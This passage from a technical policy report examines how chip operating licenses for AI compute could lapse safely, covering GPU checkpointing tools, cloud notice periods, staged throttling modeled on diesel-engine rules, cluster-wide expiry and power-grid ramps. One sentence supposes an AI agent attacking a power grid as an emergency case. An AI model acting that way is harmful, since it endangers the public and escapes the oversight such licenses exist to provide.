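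*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combines two tools to save a running GPU program. CRIU saves running Linux programs, and Nvidia's cuda-checkpoint saves the part of a program that runs on a GPU. The driver first stops accepting commands that would change the GPU's state and waits for current ones to finish. It then copies the GPU's memory into the server's memory and releases the GPU. Finally, CRIU writes the whole program to disk as a single snapshot.

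If the GPU's current work doesn't finish within 10 seconds, CRIUgpu by default cancels the checkpoint and tries to resume the job. In a drain window, this would leave the job running but unsaved, so the scheduler has to detect the failure and retry with a longer limit.

Saving a training job for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 took 77 seconds, and restoring it took 39. For a much smaller model on A100s, the save time rose from 13 seconds on one chip to 55 on four. If save time grows in proportion to the number of chips, a server with eight H100s running jobs the size of the Llama one would need about ten minutes to save them. The test machines used hard disks, so faster storage would probably shorten this.

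The method worked only within one server. When Stoyanov and colleagues wrote, cuda-checkpoint did not support NCCL, the Nvidia library that most large jobs use to exchange data between GPUs, so it could not have saved Meta's job. An owner also has to restore an Nvidia snapshot onto the same number and type of GPUs, so a job saved on four A100s can't resume on eight.

*PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, since renamed PhoenixOS, that saves a job while the GPU keeps working. Before the GPU runs each small program in the job, the system predicts which areas of memory that program will change. If one of those areas hasn't been saved yet, the system copies it first, so the snapshot stays consistent. Moving a running 13-billion-parameter model to another machine interrupted it for 0.4 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds when the GPU had to stop for the whole copy.

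A shorter pause matters little in a planned lapse, because the chip is about to stop anyway. PhoenixOS would be more useful before the lapse, when an operator could use it to save every customer's job at regular intervals without slowing the jobs much. If a chip later stopped without warning, less work would be lost.

### Jobs that suffer more than training

**Live services.** A chatbot has little to save, because its weights are already in storage and conversations are just text, but its users are waiting for answers. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds, while a 32,000-token answer from a reasoning model takes almost 11 minutes. If there isn't time to finish an answer, the server can send the text so far to another chip, which processes it and continues.

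AWS published an example for spot machines in which a small program takes a machine off the load balancer as soon as an interruption notice arrives, leaving nearly two minutes to finish open requests. This works because other machines take the new requests. If all of a hospital's chips lapse together, even a careful shutdown can only finish the scans already in progress. The hospital needs either enough warning to rent other chips or a lapsed mode that still allows inference.

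**Long simulations.** A program that models a protein for ten days and saves nothing loses five days' work on average if it stops without warning. A half-hour window won't help unless the driver can take a snapshot, which may not be possible if the simulation runs on several servers. It is safer not to start a job that the chip's licenses can't cover. A scheduler could compare the expected running time with the remaining allowance and any stored licenses. A ten-day simulation on a chip with 7.7-day licenses would then start only if the next license was already on the chip.

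Much of an AI agent's work is stored outside the chip, in files, forms and other companies' systems. If an agent orders a machine part and the chip stops before the agent records the order, the agent may order the part again when it resumes. A checkpoint of the model would not prevent this.

*Belayer* (2026) addresses a safer version of the problem, in which agents practice tasks during reinforcement learning. It saves an agent's environment while the model writes its next response, because the environment isn't changing then. If the response takes longer than the save, the save causes no delay. Software could use the same gap during a drain window. It would let the current action finish, record the result, save the environment and block the next action.

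An AI agent that controls a robot arm or a pump also needs a way to leave the equipment in a safe position. A separate controller that works without an operating license should handle this, because even a well-planned wind-down of running jobs can fail.

### How much notice cloud providers give

Cloud companies regularly take chips back from paying customers, and their notice periods are a guide to what existing software can handle. Spot machines get the shortest notice, and Google discounts them by up to 91% in return. The terms are in AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* and Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*.

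A timed reservation is much closer to an operating license, because the customer knows the end date from the start. AWS customers can reserve GPUs for a fixed period but can use them only until 30 minutes before it ends, or 60 minutes for the large linked systems that AWS calls UltraServers (AWS, *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*). AWS sends a last warning 40 minutes before the end and begins shutting machines down 10 minutes later (AWS, *Monitor Capacity Blocks using EventBridge*). Google's reservations last from one to 90 days. Google stops or deletes the machines at the end time (Google Cloud, *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*).

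| Arrangement | Notice before the machine stops |
|---|---|
| Microsoft spot machines | 30 seconds |
| Google spot machines | Up to 30 seconds to shut down, plus an optional two minutes (in preview) |
| AWS spot machines | Two minutes, but none before hibernation |
| AWS interruptible reservations | Two minutes |
| Microsoft planned maintenance | Usually 10 to 15 minutes, occasionally 30 seconds |
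| Google standard GPU machines | One hour |
| AWS timed reservations | End date known in advance, then a 10-minute warning |
| Google timed reservations | End date known in advance |

Microsoft tries to give seven days' notice when it predicts that a machine will fail, but it gives none after a hardware failure. A license provider can give more notice than most of these arrangements do, because nobody else is waiting for the chip and the lapse date is usually known in advance.

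### Sizing the drain window

The window has to be long enough for the slowest job that can reasonably save a checkpoint. The next table assumes a training step of 20 seconds, the average that Salpekar and colleagues report. Verifying the checkpoint by reading it back takes as long as writing it, and the owner may have to do both a second time.

| Task | 405 billion parameters, 100 GB/s | 2 trillion parameters, 2 TB/s | 2 trillion parameters, 100 GB/s |
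|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the current step | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Save and copy | 57 s | 14 s | 280 s |
| Read back and compare | 57 s | 14 s | 280 s |
| Repeat both once | 114 s | 28 s | 560 s |
| Total | About 4 minutes | Under 1.5 minutes | 19 minutes |

Microsoft gives spot machines thirty seconds' notice, which is too short to save the smaller model at 100 gigabytes a second. Two minutes is enough to save it but not to check it. Half an hour seems a sensible default because it covers every case in the table, as well as a 32,000-token answer or a ten-minute snapshot of an eight-chip server. Larger models or slower storage would need more time, which an owner can calculate in advance from the size of the checkpoint.

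Live services and unsaved simulations need days of notice, so a longer drain window would do little for them. The chip should send its first warning about a week ahead, or as soon as the license starts if it lasts less than a week. The early warning doesn't lengthen the drain window, because the chip works normally until the last half hour.

If the half-hour window comes out of the license's allowance, it adds no computation beyond what the provider has already approved. If the designer adds it on top of the allowance, 100,000 H100-class chips could perform another 7×10^22 operations, less than 1% of the 10^25 limit. The largest known site could perform about 5×10^23, or 5%. A chip with an added window must also record permanently that it has used it. Otherwise, an owner could restart the chip every 29 minutes and keep it running at nearly full speed indefinitely.

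### Whether a barred user should be able to save

One objection to a drain window is that it helps the people a lapse is meant to stop. A checkpoint contains all of a training run's progress so far. If a provider has refused to renew a developer's licenses, the developer can copy the 5.7-terabyte checkpoint and continue training on older chips or in another country.

But the developer could do that anyway with the previous checkpoint. Suppose a run has lasted 90 days and saves every 48 minutes. Refusing the last save destroys 24 minutes of work on average, or about 0.02% of the run. A developer who expects a refusal can save every five minutes and lose even less. Even at the longest published interval above, refusal could destroy at most a little over two hours of work.

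Stopping a running job when the license lapses mostly hurts people who weren't expecting it. A laboratory whose renewal went missing could lose days of unsaved simulation work, and an AI agent could stop halfway through a payment. These losses are also the hardest to reverse if the provider later admits a mistake.

A regulator would have to control every checkpoint, including those made while the license was valid, to keep a barred developer from resuming the job elsewhere. Banning checkpoints is impractical, because a job that stops every three hours would never finish without them. Encryption might work. A guarantee processor like the one Petrie and colleagues propose could encrypt all the data leaving a chip so that only licensed chips could read it. The final save would then be harmless, but honest developers could not move a half-trained model to another manufacturer's chips without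 permission, and they could lose the entire run if a key were lost.

Stolen chips are an exception, because a thief's jobs aren't worth protecting. Each license could set the length of the drain window, with no window for chips at high risk of theft.

An operating license is the wrong tool for an emergency, such as an AI agent attacking a power grid, so emergencies don't justify another exception. Half an hour could matter a great deal in an emergency, but a chip that had just loaded a 7.7-day license would keep running for 7.7 days, with or without a drain window at the end.

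## When a lapse reaches a whole cluster: uneven expiry, staged steps and power swings

Each chip has its own license, but a large training job uses thousands of chips as a single machine. In ordinary training, the chips wait for one another at every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs. If the license on one of 10,000 chips lapses and that chip drops to 1% of its speed, a step that normally takes 20 seconds can take more than half an hour, and the other 9,999 chips spend nearly all of that time waiting.

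### How soon the first chip lapses

Suppose a provider stops renewing licenses for a 10,000-chip job, and the expiry times are spread at random over the next 30 days. Thirty days is 43,200 minutes, so on average the first license lapses after about 4.3 minutes, and another lapses about every 4.3 minutes after that.

A job that needs every chip stops almost at once, although 99.99% of its chips still have licenses. An owner who can regroup the remaining chips loses much less. Half the chips are still licensed after 15 days, and over the whole month the fleet still provides 150,000 licensed chip-days. At 40% utilization, that is about 5×10^24 operations on H100-class chips, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. Uneven expiry therefore hurts an honest owner who didn't expect it much more than a determined one who expected it.

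Regrouping is awkward because chips come in servers, usually eight per server. After five days, 83% of the chips still have licenses, but only 23% of the servers have all eight chips licensed. At the very least, the licenses for chips in the same server should expire together.

Loading identical licenses at the same moment doesn't guarantee that they expire together. If the meter counts cycles of a clock that varies with temperature, and one chip runs 1% faster than another, a 7.7-day license lapses nearly two hours earlier on the faster chip. Differences of that size are realistic. When Meta trained Llama 3, the whole job's speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips' clocks.

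### Slow chips in real training jobs

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined five months of training jobs at ByteDance. They simulated how fast each job would have run if no part had lagged, and found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than that. Common causes included an uneven division of the model among chips and differences in the length of the training texts. These delays are mild compared with what a chip running at 1% of its speed would cause, but they show how easily a small imbalance slows a whole job.

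A slow chip can also be harder to handle than a dead one. Meta's engineers warned that a single slow chip can hold back thousands of others while appearing to work normally. Training software already replaces chips that stop responding, but it may keep a slow one in the job for hours. If a single license lapses by accident, the chip should report the lapse and leave the job, even if its lapsed mode would let it continue slowly.

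### Keeping one lapse from stopping the job

The simplest remedy is to give every license in a job the same expiry date. The chips can still renew at different times during the week before, so the provider doesn't receive 10,000 requests in the same minute. If the halt is deliberate, the owner and the regulator both know when the job will end, and the owner can plan for it.

The drawback is that everything now depends on one date, and a shared fault can make every renewal fail. According to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a machine using the company's virtual GPU licensing software can't get a license if its clock and the license server's differ by more than 10 minutes, often because one of them missed a daylight saving change. If every machine in a data center missed the same change, none could renew. NVIDIA's *License System User Guide* describes two protections that an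 operating license could copy: a group of up to nine license servers that take over from one another, and license files stored on machines with no network connection.

Stored licenses give an owner more time to fix a failed renewal, but they also need a common expiry date. Otherwise the uneven lapses will happen a week later.

Spare chips help with a few failures but not with a general refusal to renew. An owner with 10,000 working chips might keep another 100 in reserve, enough to fill about 12 servers. If expiry is random and each lapse takes a different server out of the job, the reserve runs out in 52 minutes.

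Elastic training software can continue with fewer chips, so it lasts longer. Meta's system, for example, uses 10 to 20 groups of chips, each with a copy of the model. Suppose the 10,000 chips form 20 groups of 500. The first lapse stops one group and slows the job by 5%. If nobody replaces or regroups any chips, it takes about 72 lapses on average to hit every group, so the job stops after about five hours. If the software forms new groups from the licensed chips, the job can shrink gradually over the month.

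| Remedy | If one renewal fails | If the provider refuses all renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Common expiry date | The chip still lapses, unless someone fixes the renewal before the date | The whole job stops at a known time |
| One stored license per chip | The owner has 7.7 more days to fix it | The job lasts up to 7.7 days longer |
| 1% spare chips | A spare server takes over | Random lapses use up the spares in under an hour |
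| Elastic training | The job loses about 5% to 10% of its speed until repaired | The job shrinks, and can last until few licensed chips remain |

A sensible specification would combine a common expiry date with one stored license. Owners choose whether to have spare chips and elastic software, so a regulator should assume that anyone determined to continue training has both.

### Two systems that already reduce performance in steps

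Even if chips share an expiry date, their licenses can lapse in stages. Restricting a chip a little at a time gives an honest owner several chances to notice and fix the problem before the full restrictions apply. Nvidia's virtual GPU software and the rules for diesel engines both work this way.

**Virtual GPUs.** Nvidia's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one GPU, and each machine borrows a license from a server when it starts. According to the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine that can't get a license runs normally for 20 minutes. After that, the software limits graphics to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the limit drops to 3 frames per second and CUDA programs fail.

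The version for AI and other computing work has different steps. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a machine that never had a license drops to an idle level of performance after 20 minutes, while one that had a license but lost contact with the license server keeps full performance for seven days by default. Either returns to full capability as soon as it gets a valid license.

The software's sample output comes from an H100, so timed throttling already exists on that chip. The license applies only to virtual machines using vGPU, so it is a software license rather than an operating license. But its two grace periods are worth copying, because a chip whose last license was valid is more likely to belong to an honest owner with a broken connection than a chip that has never had a license. A stolen chip may also have had a valid license, so the provider should be able to shorten the longer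 period for chips at high risk of theft.

The 20 minutes in Nvidia's timetable start when the virtual machine boots, so someone could presumably avoid the restriction by restarting the machine every 19 minutes.

Most American diesel trucks sold since 2010 inject diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. If the fluid runs out or the system fails, the engine reduces its power or limits the truck's speed until someone fixes the problem. The Environmental Protection Agency introduced these restrictions because a truck runs well without the fluid, so the driver would otherwise have little reason to refill it.

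EPA (2025) reported that, under the older steps, many vehicles slowed to as little as five miles per hour within hours of a fault; for trucks, the previous timing was four hours. In August 2025, the agency offered manufacturers a slower schedule for existing trucks in its *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2025). A separate regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inducements related to SCR* (2024), covers engines from model year 2027. The table gives the regulation's schedule for vehicles that normally average at least 25 miles per hour.

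| Stage | August 2025 guidance for existing trucks | Regulation for 2027 engines |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours | 65 mph limit at once, 60 after 6 hours |
| Middle | 30% less torque after 4,200 miles or 80 hours | 50 mph after 20 hours, 45 after 86 |
| Final | 25 mph limit after 8,400 miles or 160 hours | 25 mph after 164 hours |

The 2027 regulation also controls how each step begins. The speed limit falls by one mile per hour every five minutes, so a truck on a highway doesn't slow abruptly. Restarting the engine doesn't reset the hours, and if a fault returns within 40 hours of operation, the schedule resumes where it left off. These rules would close the gap in Nvidia's timetable.

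For tractors and other off-road machines, the guidance allows a safety override. The operator can restore full power for 30 minutes, up to three times per incident, and switching the engine off doesn't use up the remaining minutes. Generators and some pumps skip the first power reduction, because even a small one might make them useless.

### Why the diesel rules loosened

EPA relaxed the steps after farmers and truckers complained of sudden shutdowns, many caused by faulty sensors. Such a sensor can trigger the restriction even when there is plenty of fluid and no excess pollution, as EPA (2026) explains in a fact sheet. In 2021, a sensor error affected every engine brand and led to an industry-wide recall. The Small Business Administration estimated that the August 2025 change would save family farms $727 million a year. By July 2026, manufacturers had made the new software available in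 over a million engines, according to a timeline from EPA (2026).

In March 2026, the agency also told manufacturers that they could replace the unreliable fluid-quality sensors with sensors that measure nitrogen oxides. On 9 July, EPA (2026) proposed removing all power and speed restrictions from new engines and alerting drivers with lights or sounds instead. *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) reported that fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November.

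Eight environmental groups object that this would remove the only real safeguard. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026), they estimate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, nitrogen oxides from all heavy vehicles could rise by up to 38% between 2027 and 2055. The estimate comes from opponents of the proposal, but a few offenders could plausibly cause much of the pollution, because a truck without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much.

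Operating licenses could be weakened in the same way. If harmless faults regularly stopped chips, owners would have a good argument for abolishing the whole system, including the part that hinders frontier training. Replacing restrictions with alerts would be even less effective for chips than for trucks. An alert may prompt a trucker to refill the tank, since most truckers have no particular wish to pollute, but a developer whose licenses the provider has refused already knows about the problem and wants to continue anyway.

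### A schedule for a staged lapse

The steps after a lapse should be to warn the owner, let running jobs drain, limit the links outside each pod, slow the chips and finally halt them. Slowing the chips before limiting the links would hurt a hospital's service as much as a training run. Limiting the links first stops most large jobs while services that fit inside a pod continue at full speed.

The next table applies this order to 100,000 H100-class chips, again at 40% utilization. At full speed, they perform about 3.5×10^24 operations a day.

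| Time from expiry | What the chips can do | Operations possible |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days before | Work normally while the owner receives warnings | Covered by the license |
| Last 30 minutes | Finish or save current work | Covered by the license |
| First 2 days after | Run at full speed within pods, with slow outside links | 6.9×10^24 |
| Next 5 days | Run at 15% speed, with slow outside links | 2.6×10^24 |
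| After 7 days | Nothing, or only what the license allows permanently | Zero for a full halt |

The two restricted stages total 9.5×10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 limit. An operator would struggle to use those operations for one model. Even an operator who had prepared low-communication software and kept 80% of full speed during the first two days would add only about 1% of the computation used to train Grok 4.

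As with a grace period, the length of each stage should depend on the size of the fleet. A site with 700,000 chips would reach the same total in a seventh of the time, so its two stages should last about 7 and 17 hours. A stolen chip should go straight to the last stage. A deliberate halt might end in a permanent restricted mode that leaves services running.

All the chips in a job should change stage together, or the uneven lapses will return at every step. They should count from a shared date and save their place in the schedule when the power goes off. The license should also specify what happens after a temporary renewal. If a one-day license restarted the schedule, the owner would get another week of partial operation as well.

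A version of the tractor override could be useful for hospitals. Three half-hour periods at full speed would let 100,000 chips do about 2×10^23 operations, or 2% of the 10^25 limit. The chips would have to keep a permanent count of the periods used, and each owner should have to use them on the whole fleet at once. Otherwise, an operator could rotate the periods among pods and keep part of a job at full speed for days.

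### What happens to the power supply

Giving every chip in a job the same expiry date prevents some from stopping before others, but it also makes their power demand fall all at once. A one-gigawatt site holds about 625,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly 1,600 watts each including cooling. If halted chips still draw a fifth of their normal power, a lapse across the site removes 800 megawatts of demand. The chips' part of that drop can happen in seconds, though cooling equipment slows down more gradually.

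Power grids have to match generation to demand continuously. When demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce too much power, and frequency and voltage rise. Utilities plan for power stations to fail without warning, but they have much less experience with sudden losses of demand.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disconnected, all of it from data centers, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 megawatts.

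The data centers' own protective equipment had switched them to backup power. The utility hadn't disconnected any of them. Power Magazine reports that the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage.

Many backup systems respond to the number of voltage dips within a short period. NS Energy reported that about 1,260 megawatts of data center load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Staff at many of the data centers had to reconnect the equipment to the grid by hand, according to Data Center Dynamics. Separate buildings acted as one very large customer because their settings were identical, and a common expiry date would have the same effect.

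At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, another 230-kilovolt fault in the same region caused a larger event, sending about 3,800 megawatts of load to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) records it as the largest such transfer for PJM, the regional grid operator. The American Public Power Association reports that total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts and that PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 the standard allows.

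These events caused no serious outage, so a grid of PJM's size could probably handle a lapse at a single site. But if the United States has 72% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, and all of them were running on licenses that expired at the same time, a halt would cut demand on the country's grids by almost 19 gigawatts, about five times the July 2026 loss. Licenses for chips in one job should expire together, but licenses at different sites should expire at different times.

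In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending how utilities should study, connect and operate large loads. After the 2026 event, PJM began considering changes to its requirements for ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. Ride-through standards wouldn't prevent a sudden drop in demand when licenses lapse, because a lapse involves no grid disturbance. The site's agreement with the utility would also need to limit how fast its demand may fall.

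### Smoothing the fall

AI training already causes large power swings because thousands of chips start and pause computing at the same time. During Llama 3's training, Meta saw power demand change by tens of megawatts when its chips paused to save work or exchange data, and when the whole job started or stopped.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written with engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compares three ways to reduce power swings. Software can give the chips extra work whenever their power use drops. The chips' hardware can keep power above a minimum and limit how quickly it changes. The site can also install batteries that charge when the chips draw less and discharge when they draw more. Nvidia has built the hardware method into its recent GB200 and GB300 systems. If a job suddenly stops, the chip can run useless operations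 so that its power use falls gradually.

Halting chips in small batches lowers a site's power demand gradually when the chips serve separate users, but not when the whole site is training one model. In that case, once the first batch halts, every other chip in the job waits for it, and most of the site's power demand disappears. The ramp therefore has to control electrical power separately from useful work.

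The July 2026 event gives a rough basis for choosing the speed. PJM absorbed about 3,800 megawatts in nine minutes, or some 420 megawatts a minute. That was an emergency response, so a planned lapse at one site should use only a small part of it. If the site may use a tenth, its demand can fall by about 40 megawatts a minute:

ramp time = demand removed ÷ permitted rate = 800 MW ÷ 40 MW per minute = 20 minutes

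The chips can follow this rule without coordinating. All of them stop useful work at the same moment, then switch to dummy operations that can't use the owner's data. Each chip uses its device number to calculate a delay of up to 20 minutes, runs the dummy operations for that long, and then goes idle. If 625,000 chips are spread evenly over the 20 minutes, about 520 go idle each second, and demand falls by two thirds of a megawatt per second.

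The dummy work would use about 133 megawatt-hours more than the idle chips would draw. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $9,300, which is trivial for a site of this size. The work produces nothing the owner can use, so the ramp adds no training computation. In Petrie's silicon design, however, the security blocks can't do any arithmetic, including dummy work, without an allowance, so these chips would have to reserve 20 minutes of their license for the ramp.

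The dummy work should start whenever power falls sharply, not only when the license runs out. A job often stops training during the drain window, while the chips save their work, so most of the drop in power may come before the lapse.

Forty megawatts a minute is a starting point for a grid as large as PJM's. On a grid a tenth of that size, the same reasoning gives 4 megawatts a minute, so the ramp would take three hours and 20 minutes. The local utility would also have to check whether the nearest substations could keep their voltage within limits. A site on a small or weak grid might also need batteries. It would need them in any case if a faulty chip design could cut power without running the dummy work.

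The chips should enforce the delay themselves, so that nobody who controls the license provider can bypass it. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the provider could use a mass lapse to disrupt the grid.

### Bringing the chips back

When new licenses arrive, power demand can jump suddenly instead of dropping. Nvidia's vGPU software restores full performance immediately, which is convenient for one virtual machine. If a one-gigawatt site did the same, it could add 800 megawatts of demand before generators had time to respond. The chips should therefore ramp up at an agreed rate too. The utility may want that rate to be slower than the ramp down if it has to start another power station first.

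Staff first check that cooling, storage and the network work, that the license servers are running, and that all the clocks are synchronized. They then load the new licenses while the chips stay idle. Each chip should report its license number, expiry date and current stage, so that software can find any that failed to renew.

Some renewals will probably have failed. If one renewal in 10,000 fails on average, the chance that all 10,000 chips in a job renew successfully is 37%. Spare servers can replace the few chips that fail to renew.

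Services for hospitals and other urgent users should return next. They usually need few chips and can start one server at a time, so they add little to the site's power demand. Other customers' services can follow in batches, with enough time between them for the cooling and power supply to settle.

Large training jobs restart last because they need thousands of working chips at once. Before restarting one, the operator should time a short calculation on every chip and test the links between them. A single chip stuck at 15% of its speed after renewal would slow the whole job to about that level. In a job of 10,000 chips, that would waste as much computing power as losing 8,500 of them. After these tests, the operator can load the last checkpoint, run a few steps to confirm that the results are normal, and raise the power gradually as the job gets up to speed.
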